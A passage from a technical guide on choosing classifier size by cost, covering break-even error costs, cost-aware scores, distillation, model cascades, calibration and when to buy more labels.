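If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the filter should flag everything with a predicted probability above 4.8%. Comparing sizes at equal false-alarm rates is a fair test of which is better at telling the classes apart. To decide which size to use, a team should set each size's threshold to minimise its total loss on validation data, then compare the totals. The 4.8% threshold depends on predicted probabilities matching real frequencies, and fine-tuned encoders give a score for every class that a team can correct for this. *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* points out that commercial prompted models usually return only a label or a score that is hard to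 compare between versions.

The classifier also has to be able to prevent the errors. In the receipt system, a list of key phrases decides which lines reach the classifier, and in the study this list missed between 14% and 25% of the lines in each category. A larger classifier cannot recover those lines, so a team should measure Δm and Δa on the output of the whole system.

### When the gain is uncertain

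The break-even cost of an error is inversely proportional to the accuracy gain, so it is uncertain whenever the gain is. In the earlier paired-test example, the true gain was probably between 0.2 and 0.8 points. At the H100 costs used here, that puts the break-even cost of 1,000 errors between 5 and 19 cents.

Calculating the net saving at both ends of the range makes the decision easier. Suppose an error costs one cent and the larger model needs $200 of extra tuning.

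| Items over the lifetime | Gain of 0.2 points | Gain of 0.5 points | Gain of 0.8 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | −$180 | −$150 | −$120 |
| 10 million | −$4 | $296 | $596 |
| 100 million | $1,762 | $4,762 | $7,762 |

Across the whole range of possible gains, the larger model loses money with one million items and saves money with 100 million, so more testing would change neither decision. With 10 million items, the decision depends on the true gain, but the team risks $4 by going ahead, which is less than labelling more test items would cost.

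The net saving is linear in the accuracy gain, so a team that cares only about its average result can use its average estimate of the gain. The same holds for an uncertain error cost, L. If L is equally likely to be anywhere from 1 to 9 cents, the team can use 5 cents. A team that could not survive the worst values in the range should consider those separately.

### Scores that combine accuracy and cost

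Many comparisons leave out the cost of errors and rank models by a single score. The simplest such score is accuracy per parameter, which almost always favors the smallest model. The 17M Ettin encoder gets 4.7 GLUE points per million parameters and the 1B one gets 0.09, so the larger model would need a GLUE score of several thousand to rank higher. Parameter count is also a poor measure of inference cost. The small neural network in the receipt study has 34 times as many parameters as the character model but runs 3.5 times faster, because the character model spends most of its running time splitting the text into pieces.

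*Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* divides by money instead of parameters and adds a penalty for slow answers:

score = F1 / cost × e^(−latency / τ)

Latency is the median response time, and τ represents how patient users are. The study used 250, 500 and 1,000 milliseconds for τ. DistilBERT, the smallest model, scored highest on all four benchmarks at all three settings. But the score rewards speed without limit. A program that calls every film review positive has a macro-F1 of 33 and runs almost instantly, so it would score higher than every model in the study.

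The break-even rule gives different answers from the same data. The next table uses the study's accuracies and its running costs per million requests. SST-2 contains short phrases from film reviews, AG News contains articles on four topics, and DBPedia contains descriptions of 14 kinds of things.

| Benchmark | Highest score | Cheapest overall once an error costs more than | Prompted model pays above |
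|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | DistilBERT | RoBERTa, $0.001 | $0.06 |
| SST-2 | DistilBERT | BERT, $0.0003 | Never |
| AG News | DistilBERT | RoBERTa, $0.0008 | Never |
| DBPedia | DistilBERT | DistilBERT at any cost | Never |

On three of the four benchmarks, a larger encoder is the better choice if each error costs at least a tenth of a cent. The accuracy difference on AG News is 19 items out of 3,800, so it may be due to chance. The differences on IMDB and SST-2 are 2.1 and 0.9 percentage points, each measured on more than 10,000 items.

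The study concludes that fine-tuned encoders are the dominant choice on IMDB too, because prompting adds less than two points of F1 at a far higher running cost. Whether that conclusion holds when errors also cost money depends on the cost of each error. The table shows the total cost for a million reviews if, as before, a worker paid $20 an hour spends 30 seconds correcting each mistake.

| Model | Accuracy | Running cost | Cost of corrections | Total |
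|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 92.74% | $12 | $12,100 | $12,112 |
| RoBERTa | 94.84% | $33 | $8,600 | $8,633 |
| GPT-4o, no examples in the prompt | 96.11% | $843 | $6,483 | $7,326 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, no examples in the prompt | 96.45% | $1,175 | $5,917 | $7,092 |

The highest-scoring model is much more expensive than the other three. If nobody corrects the mistakes and each one costs a tenth of a cent or less, DistilBERT is the cheapest overall. The comparison may favor the prompted models, because the reviews have been public for many years and those models may have seen them in pretraining. The study also left out fine-tuned models larger than RoBERTa, and one of these might have matched the prompted models at a much lower running cost.

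The study rejects weighted sums of accuracy, latency and cost on the ground that the weights would be arbitrary. A weight is arbitrary only if it stands for nothing. Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, give each weight a meaning in dollars. Their price of error is the amount that an organisation would pay to avoid one mistake, and their price of latency is what it would pay to save a second of waiting. The cost of a query is then

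running cost + price of latency × seconds + price of error × (1 if the answer is wrong, otherwise 0)

and the best model has the lowest average. The break-even rule is the same calculation for two models, with the one-off cost added and the waiting time left out.

They also object to ratios such as cost divided by accuracy, which some researchers interpret as the price of one correct answer. A model that is right half the time would need two attempts on average, so its price per correct answer would be twice its price per attempt. This holds only if the attempts are independent, but a model that fails a question once will often fail it again. A classifier with a head is the extreme case because it gives the same answer every time.

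A price on errors is only as good as the estimate behind it. Zellinger and Thomson work one out for medical diagnosis from malpractice claims. A claim costs about $500,000, two thirds of claims involve a real error, and a doctor faces one claim per 100,000 diagnoses. If one diagnosis in 100 is wrong, the average cost of an error is

$500,000 × (2/3 × 1/100,000) / (1/100) = $333

They give the answer as about $1,000 before deriving $333. The calculation counts only payments to patients who sue, not the harm to those who don't. The rate of one in 100 is their own rough estimate, and a rate of one in 20 would give $67.

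An estimate this rough can still be good enough. In the main experiment, six large generative models answered 500 of the hardest questions in a mathematics benchmark. Reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, cost 10 to 100 times as much per question as the others and made far fewer mistakes. They were the better choice once an error cost more than 20 cents, according to the results, although the abstract gives one cent. Either figure is far below $67. Waiting time mattered more, raising the threshold to about $10 when a minute of delay cost up to $5.

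Zellinger and Thomson conclude that people who automate meaningful human work should usually use the most powerful model available. They limit this to tasks that a person would otherwise do, which excludes jobs such as processing large numbers of database records, the purpose of many classifiers. Their framework also assigns every error the same price, though a thousand identical mistakes about one customer may do more damage than a thousand scattered ones. It omits one-off costs, which determine the right choice for a team with a small volume.

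## Getting more accuracy without running a larger model on everything

Even when a larger model is worth its cost, a team may be unable to run it on every input because of a response-time limit, a shortage of graphics cards, or the expense of moving from a cheap processor to a costlier one. It can instead train a small model on a larger one's outputs (distillation), run the larger model only on difficult inputs (a cascade), or label more examples.

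### Distillation

In distillation, a small model (the student) learns from the true labels and also from the probabilities that a larger model (the teacher) gives to every class. A label records only that a complaint is about billing. A teacher that gives billing 95% and refunds 5% also tells the student that the text resembles a refund request. The usual loss, the quantity that training reduces, is

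loss = α × CE(label, student) + (1 − α) × T² × KL(teacher ‖ student)

CE, the cross-entropy, is the negative natural log of the probability that the student assigns to the correct class. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's and is zero when they match. The constant α sets the balance between the two.

The KL term divides both models' scores by the temperature T before applying softmax. If the teacher's scores for three classes are 6, 3 and 0, its probabilities are 95.0%, 4.7% and 0.2% at T = 1, but 78.6%, 17.5% and 3.9% at T = 2. A higher temperature therefore gives the less likely classes more influence. It also weakens the term's effect on the weights, which the factor T² compensates for.

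The Ettin rerankers used a simpler loss because a reranker outputs one score instead of a probability per class. Hugging Face trained all six sizes to minimize the squared difference between their scores and those of a 1.54B teacher, using about 143 million query-document pairs and no true labels. On a retrieval benchmark with a maximum score of 1, the 1B student scored 0.6114 and the teacher 0.6115, with the student running at 2.4 times the teacher's throughput. The 400M student scored within 0.0024 of the teacher at 4.5 times its throughput.

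Hugging Face did not publish a version of these encoders trained on human labels, so the gain from distillation is unknown. The teacher probably also limits the students' scores. A 4B reranker from Alibaba scores 0.6367 on the same benchmark, and Hugging Face expects that closing the gap would take a stronger teacher.

A word-sense model, which picks the dictionary meaning a word has in a given sentence, gives a better idea of the gain. The developer sign first trained a 1B encoder as the teacher, described in *Ettin-1B-WSD* (2026), which scored 81.4% on a standard set of 7,247 examples. Distillation with α = 0.3 and T = 2 raised the student, described in sign's *Ettin-150m-WSD* (2026), from 80.1% to 80.8%, closing about half of its gap to the teacher.

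The improvement came from training the student on the teacher's probabilities for about a million unlabelled prompts made from Wikipedia sentences. Without these prompts, stronger distillation and longer training left the model at about 80.0%. On a separate set of dictionary examples, the student stayed at 75.9%, against the teacher's 80.3%. The 0.7-point gain is also small enough that trying many recipes on the same benchmark could explain part of it.

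### How distillation fails

A teacher that has memorised its training set gives nearly 100% probability to the correct class of every training example, so its predictions add almost nothing to the labels. Tran, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *GoiBERT*, avoided this by splitting the training data into five parts and training five copies of a 559M-parameter Vietnamese encoder, each on four parts, to predict labels for the fifth. Adding these predictions to the student's training changed the scores of a 49M student by 0.9 to 1.9 points on three tasks, and those of a 26M student by −0.6 to 3.0 points.

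Some tasks need more capacity than the student has. Across three classification tasks, the 49M student averaged 80.2 and its teacher 80.0. On natural language inference, the kind of task that MNLI tests, the student scored 78.5 and the teacher 86.2. That task also gained the most between the smaller student and the larger one, 2.7 points against an average of 0.9 on the others. A team can compare two small sizes in this way before it trains a teacher. If accuracy still rises steeply between them, a small student will probably not catch up with the teacher.

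Very small students are also hurt more by overconfident teachers. In *Trust the uncertain teacher*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) distilled a BERT teacher that sorts banking requests into 77 kinds. Compared with plain distillation, training the teacher to stay uncertain on hard examples and correcting some of its errors raised a six-layer student from 93.0% to 93.8% and a much narrower four-layer student from 80.8% to 91.2%.

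Distilling from a weak teacher can make a classifier less accurate. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (Lanzillotta, Sarnthein et al., 2025) compared image classifiers trained with and without a teacher on six small and medium-sized datasets. Distillation helped on five but hurt on the largest, a set of 75,750 photographs of food. The teacher there reached only 70.8% accuracy, and the distilled student scored 75.1%, compared with 81.8% for one trained on labels.

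The same study found that distillation helps most when the student has few training examples. On CIFAR-100, it added 25 points of accuracy with a tenth of the training data and 2 points with all of it. But the teacher was trained on the full set, so its outputs carried information from labels missing from the student's smaller set. A team with few labels won't have such a teacher unless a larger model has already been trained on the subject with other data.

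The teacher also has to process the training inputs. *LLM on a Budget* (2025) describes the cost of labelling very large datasets with a slow teacher as a common problem. The cost depends on the kind of teacher. At $2.74 an hour for an H100, the 1B Ettin reranker scores a million pairs for about 80 cents. The 4B Qwen model in the Mastercard study, which writes out its answers, would need 456 hours for the same number, or about $1,250. Some providers also forbid using their models as teachers, including TypeSafe AI, whose commercial classifier Jev returns a label and a probability in one pass.

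### Distilled models on a size curve

Many small pretrained models are already distilled, and including them can distort a curve of accuracy against size. In tests by Weller and colleagues, MiniLM, a distilled encoder with 33M weights, averages 84.6 on GLUE, while the undistilled 32M Ettin averages 83.5. But MiniLM also has more weights outside the embedding lookup table. On the Ettin curve, a model with as many weights outside the table would score about 85, so this comparison alone is weak evidence that distillation improves accuracy.

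The distortion is clearer in the older BERT models. BERT-small, which is about MiniLM's size but was pretrained without distillation, scores 79.0, and the 110M-parameter BERT scores 84.7. Moving from BERT-small to BERT gains 5.7 points, while moving from MiniLM to BERT gains 0.1. A curve that mixes distilled small models with undistilled large ones therefore understates how much a larger model helps.

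### What a cascade costs

In a cascade, the small model classifies every input and passes on those it is unsure about. If k_small and k_large are the costs per input and p is the share passed on, then

expected cost = k_small + p × k_large

This is less than k_large, the cost of running the larger model on everything, when

p < 1 − k_small / k_large

The table applies the formula to the 17M and 1B Ettin rerankers, using the speeds and prices ($2.74 and $0.29 an hour) from the earlier sections.

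| | H100 | Desktop processor |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of large model ÷ cost of small model | 8 | 127 |
| Cascade saves money if p is below | 87.5% | 99.2% |
| Cost at p = 20%, relative to the large model | 32.5% | 20.8% |
| Cost at p = 20%, relative to the small model | 2.6 times | 26.4 times |
| Saving against the large model, per million inputs | $0.55 | $30 |

When the cost ratio is high, the small model adds so little that the cascade's cost depends almost entirely on p, but when the ratio is low, the saving can disappear. *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (2026) prices cascades that start with Jev. With a cheap second model and a strict confidence threshold, doubling Jev's price raised the cascade's cost to 99.8% of the cost of using the second model alone.

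On the H100, the cascade saves so little money that the choice depends on accuracy. If the cascade makes 1,000 more errors per million inputs than the larger model, it is the better choice only when an error costs less than 0.055 cents. Zellinger and Thomson found a similar limit for large generative models. Sending every question straight to the big model was better once an error cost more than 10 cents and waiting time cost little.

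The saving in capacity is worth more. At peak load, the service in the previous section needed a second card, at $24,000 a year, to run the 1B encoder. A cascade that sent 20% of requests to the 1B encoder would keep one card about 52% busy, so the service wouldn't need the second card.

### Why the small model's confidence matters

The small model's confidence is usually the highest probability it gives to any class, and the cascade passes inputs below a confidence threshold to the large model. Suppose the small model is 90% accurate and the large one 95%. If confidence were unrelated to correctness, passing on the least confident 20% of inputs would give 91% accuracy, the same as passing on a random 20%. Passing on 20% gets close to 95% only if the small model's mistakes are concentrated among its least confident answers.

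Two properties of the confidence matter. A model is calibrated if, among the answers it gives with 90% confidence, 90% are right. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration-Aware Uncertainty Cascades for Efficient Heterogeneous Model Collaboration*, prove a lower bound for the accuracy of the answers that the small model keeps:

accuracy of kept answers ≥ τ − ε / q

Here τ is the threshold, ε is the average gap between confidence and real accuracy, and q is the share of answers kept. If τ = 95%, ε = 2 points and q = 80%, accuracy on the kept answers is at least 92.5%. Dividing the classifier's raw scores by a temperature fitted on validation data usually narrows the gap.

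The confidence also has to rank right answers above wrong ones. A model that assigns 90% confidence to every input and is right 90% of the time is perfectly calibrated but useless for a cascade. In *Does System One Transfer?*, Fadli, Rusdah and colleagues (2026) tested Jev on regional languages of Indonesia. Its calibration was no worse overall than on Indonesian, but it ranked its own errors less well, so a given threshold caught fewer of them.

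### Measured cascades

*AutoRelAnnotator* (Rokon, Desai and colleagues, 2026) describes a cascade that Walmart runs to rate, on a five-point scale, how relevant an advertised product is to a search. Its three fine-tuned classifiers are an encoder with 184M weights, Gemma with 2B and Llama with 8B. If all three have low confidence, the cascade takes a vote among them.

| Who decides | Share of inputs | Accuracy on those inputs | Accuracy of that model on all inputs |
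|---|---|---|---|
| 184M encoder | 74.5% | 91.2% | 87.5% |
| Gemma 2B | 12.5% | 86.8% | 88.2% |
| Llama 8B | 5.9% | 84.5% | 88.9% |
| Vote | 7.1% | 79.2% | – |

The cascade scored 89.1%, within the margin of error of Llama alone. Rokon and colleagues report that it halves Llama's cost, but their timings imply a larger saving. The first model takes 5 milliseconds per input, Gemma takes 50 and Llama takes 200. Since 25.5% of inputs reach Gemma and 13% reach Llama, an average input takes 5 + 0.255 × 50 + 0.13 × 200 ≈ 44 milliseconds, or 22% of Llama's time.

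The cascade scored 88.2% without calibration, 88.5% with one correction for all classes, and 89.1% with a separate correction for each predicted class. The separate corrections helped because the models were overconfident on the extreme grades and underconfident on the middle ones. They required 50,000 labelled examples, and the company repeats the calibration every quarter. The full system scores 1.6 points higher than the 184M encoder alone and takes about nine times as long to run.

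A middle model is worth including if the share of inputs it settles, out of those that reach it, is larger than the ratio of its cost to the next model's cost. Gemma costs a quarter of what Llama does and settles about half of the inputs it receives, so it is worth including. Adding more models eventually stops reducing computation. When Zhang and colleagues added models one at a time to an ImageNet cascade, the computation per image fell from 47.8 billion operations to 17.7 billion with four models, then rose again. Accuracy slipped from 86.7% to 86.1%.

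Fadli and colleagues tested nine cascades and fixed the share of inputs to pass to the second model before they saw the test results. Six beat the better of their two models, two fell slightly short, and one was clearly worse. The best sent Jev's 30% least confident emotion labels to a fine-tuned encoder. It reached a macro-F1 of 67.6, compared with 62.9 for Jev alone and 64.7 for the encoder alone, because the two models made different mistakes. The clearly worse cascade passed on only 5% because the second model had looked weak on a small validation sample. That model was stronger than Jev on the test set, so the cascade used it too rarely.

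The word-sense models also form a cascade, in which the 150M model passes 9% of inputs to its 1B teacher. According to sign, this gives 81.0% accuracy at 23% of the teacher's inference cost. The current 150M model reaches 80.8% alone, so the second stage adds about 15 correct answers in 7,247.

### Latency in a cascade

In a cascade, an input that the small model passes on has to wait for both models, so the slowest responses get slower even though the average and median response times fall. If the small model passes on more than 5% of inputs, the 95th percentile usually falls among those that went through both models, so a cascade can exceed a response time limit that the larger model alone would meet. Under heavy load, the slowest responses can instead get faster, because the larger model receives fewer requests and its queue shrinks.

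*Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026) reports on cascades that score students' work with small and large models from three companies. The cascades cut median latency by 61% to 82% and cost by 49% to 81%. The Gemini pair saved the most on both, but it was also the only pair that agreed with human scorers clearly less than its large model did alone, because the small model's confidence was a poor guide to its errors.

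### More labels or a larger model

Rokon and colleagues also trained each of their three classifiers on 50,000 and on 1.2 million labelled examples, a 24-fold increase or 4.6 doublings.

| Model | 50,000 labels | 1.2 million labels | Gain per doubling of labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 184M encoder | 81.3% | 87.5% | 1.4 |
| Gemma 2B | 78.9% | 88.2% | 2.0 |
| Llama 8B | 79.3% | 88.9% | 2.1 |

With 50,000 labels, the 8B model was 2 points less accurate than the encoder, so a larger model would have been a waste. Doubling the labels would cost $25,000 at the company's price of 50 cents per label and add about 1.4 points to the encoder's accuracy, if it kept improving at the average rate.

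Doubling the 1.2 million labels again would cost $600,000 and add 1.4 points. Moving to the 8B model adds the same amount for about $160 of extra training and at most $150 per million items in running costs, at $2.74 an hour. The $600,000 would pay for running the 8B model on about four billion items.

Labels don't raise the cost per prediction, so the break-even rule counts them as a one-off cost. If an error costs 10 cents, the first doubling of the labels recovers its cost after $25,000 / (0.014 × $0.10), or about 18 million items.

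A larger model can be more accurate even when labels are few. *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?* (2026) compared classifiers trained on 500 labels, plus a validation set, with published methods that used all the labels. Across 13 tests, a fine-tuned encoder closed a median of 59% of the gap between prompted Jev and the published method, and a Qwen model trained with LoRA closed 97%. Qwen needed 1.03 GPU-hours and the encoder 0.37, a difference of about $2. Both models had the same labels, so Qwen's advantage probably came from pretraining, as on ARC-Challenge. Walmart's relevance grades may depend more on the company's own rules, which no model could learn in advance.

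Learning curves can also flatten early. *Train After You Measure* (2026) fine-tuned a 0.8B model to sort one person's email. Accuracy rose by 36 points per 100 labels at first, by less than one point per 100 from about 300 labels on, and then fell. The test set was small, so a few emails could account for the late changes. A 4B model trailed a simple baseline on two of the email fields at every number of labels.

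A team can avoid buying labels it doesn't need by labelling in steps and retraining after each step. *Efficiently Estimating Data Efficiency for Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) found that reaching 95% of human-level performance this way took five extra training runs on average. Labelling 5,000 examples at once would cost $2,500 at Walmart's price. If 1,000 were enough, labelling in steps would save $2,000 on labels. Five extra runs of a small classifier are unlikely to cost that much unless an engineer supervises each one.

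### An order in which to try them

1. Give the small model a classification head and the fastest serving settings, and do the same for the larger one, which may then fit the limits that ruled it out.
2. Train the small model on a quarter, a half and all of the labels. If the last doubling still added accuracy, price the next one with the break-even rule. Fix wrong labels before buying new ones.
3. Train the larger model once, even if it is too slow to deploy. Its lead over the small model is a rough guide to what distillation or a cascade can add, and the same model can serve as the teacher or the second stage. If the lead is too small to pay for, stop here.
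4. Distil the larger model into the small one, using unlabelled inputs from the real stream as well as the labelled set. Compare the student with the same model trained on labels alone.
5. If a worthwhile gap remains, build a cascade with the distilled student as the first stage. Choose the threshold on validation data, then check the accuracy, the share passed on and the 95th percentile of latency on fresh inputs.
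6. Recheck the share passed on every few months. If it rises, the inputs have probably changed, and the cascade's cost will rise with it.
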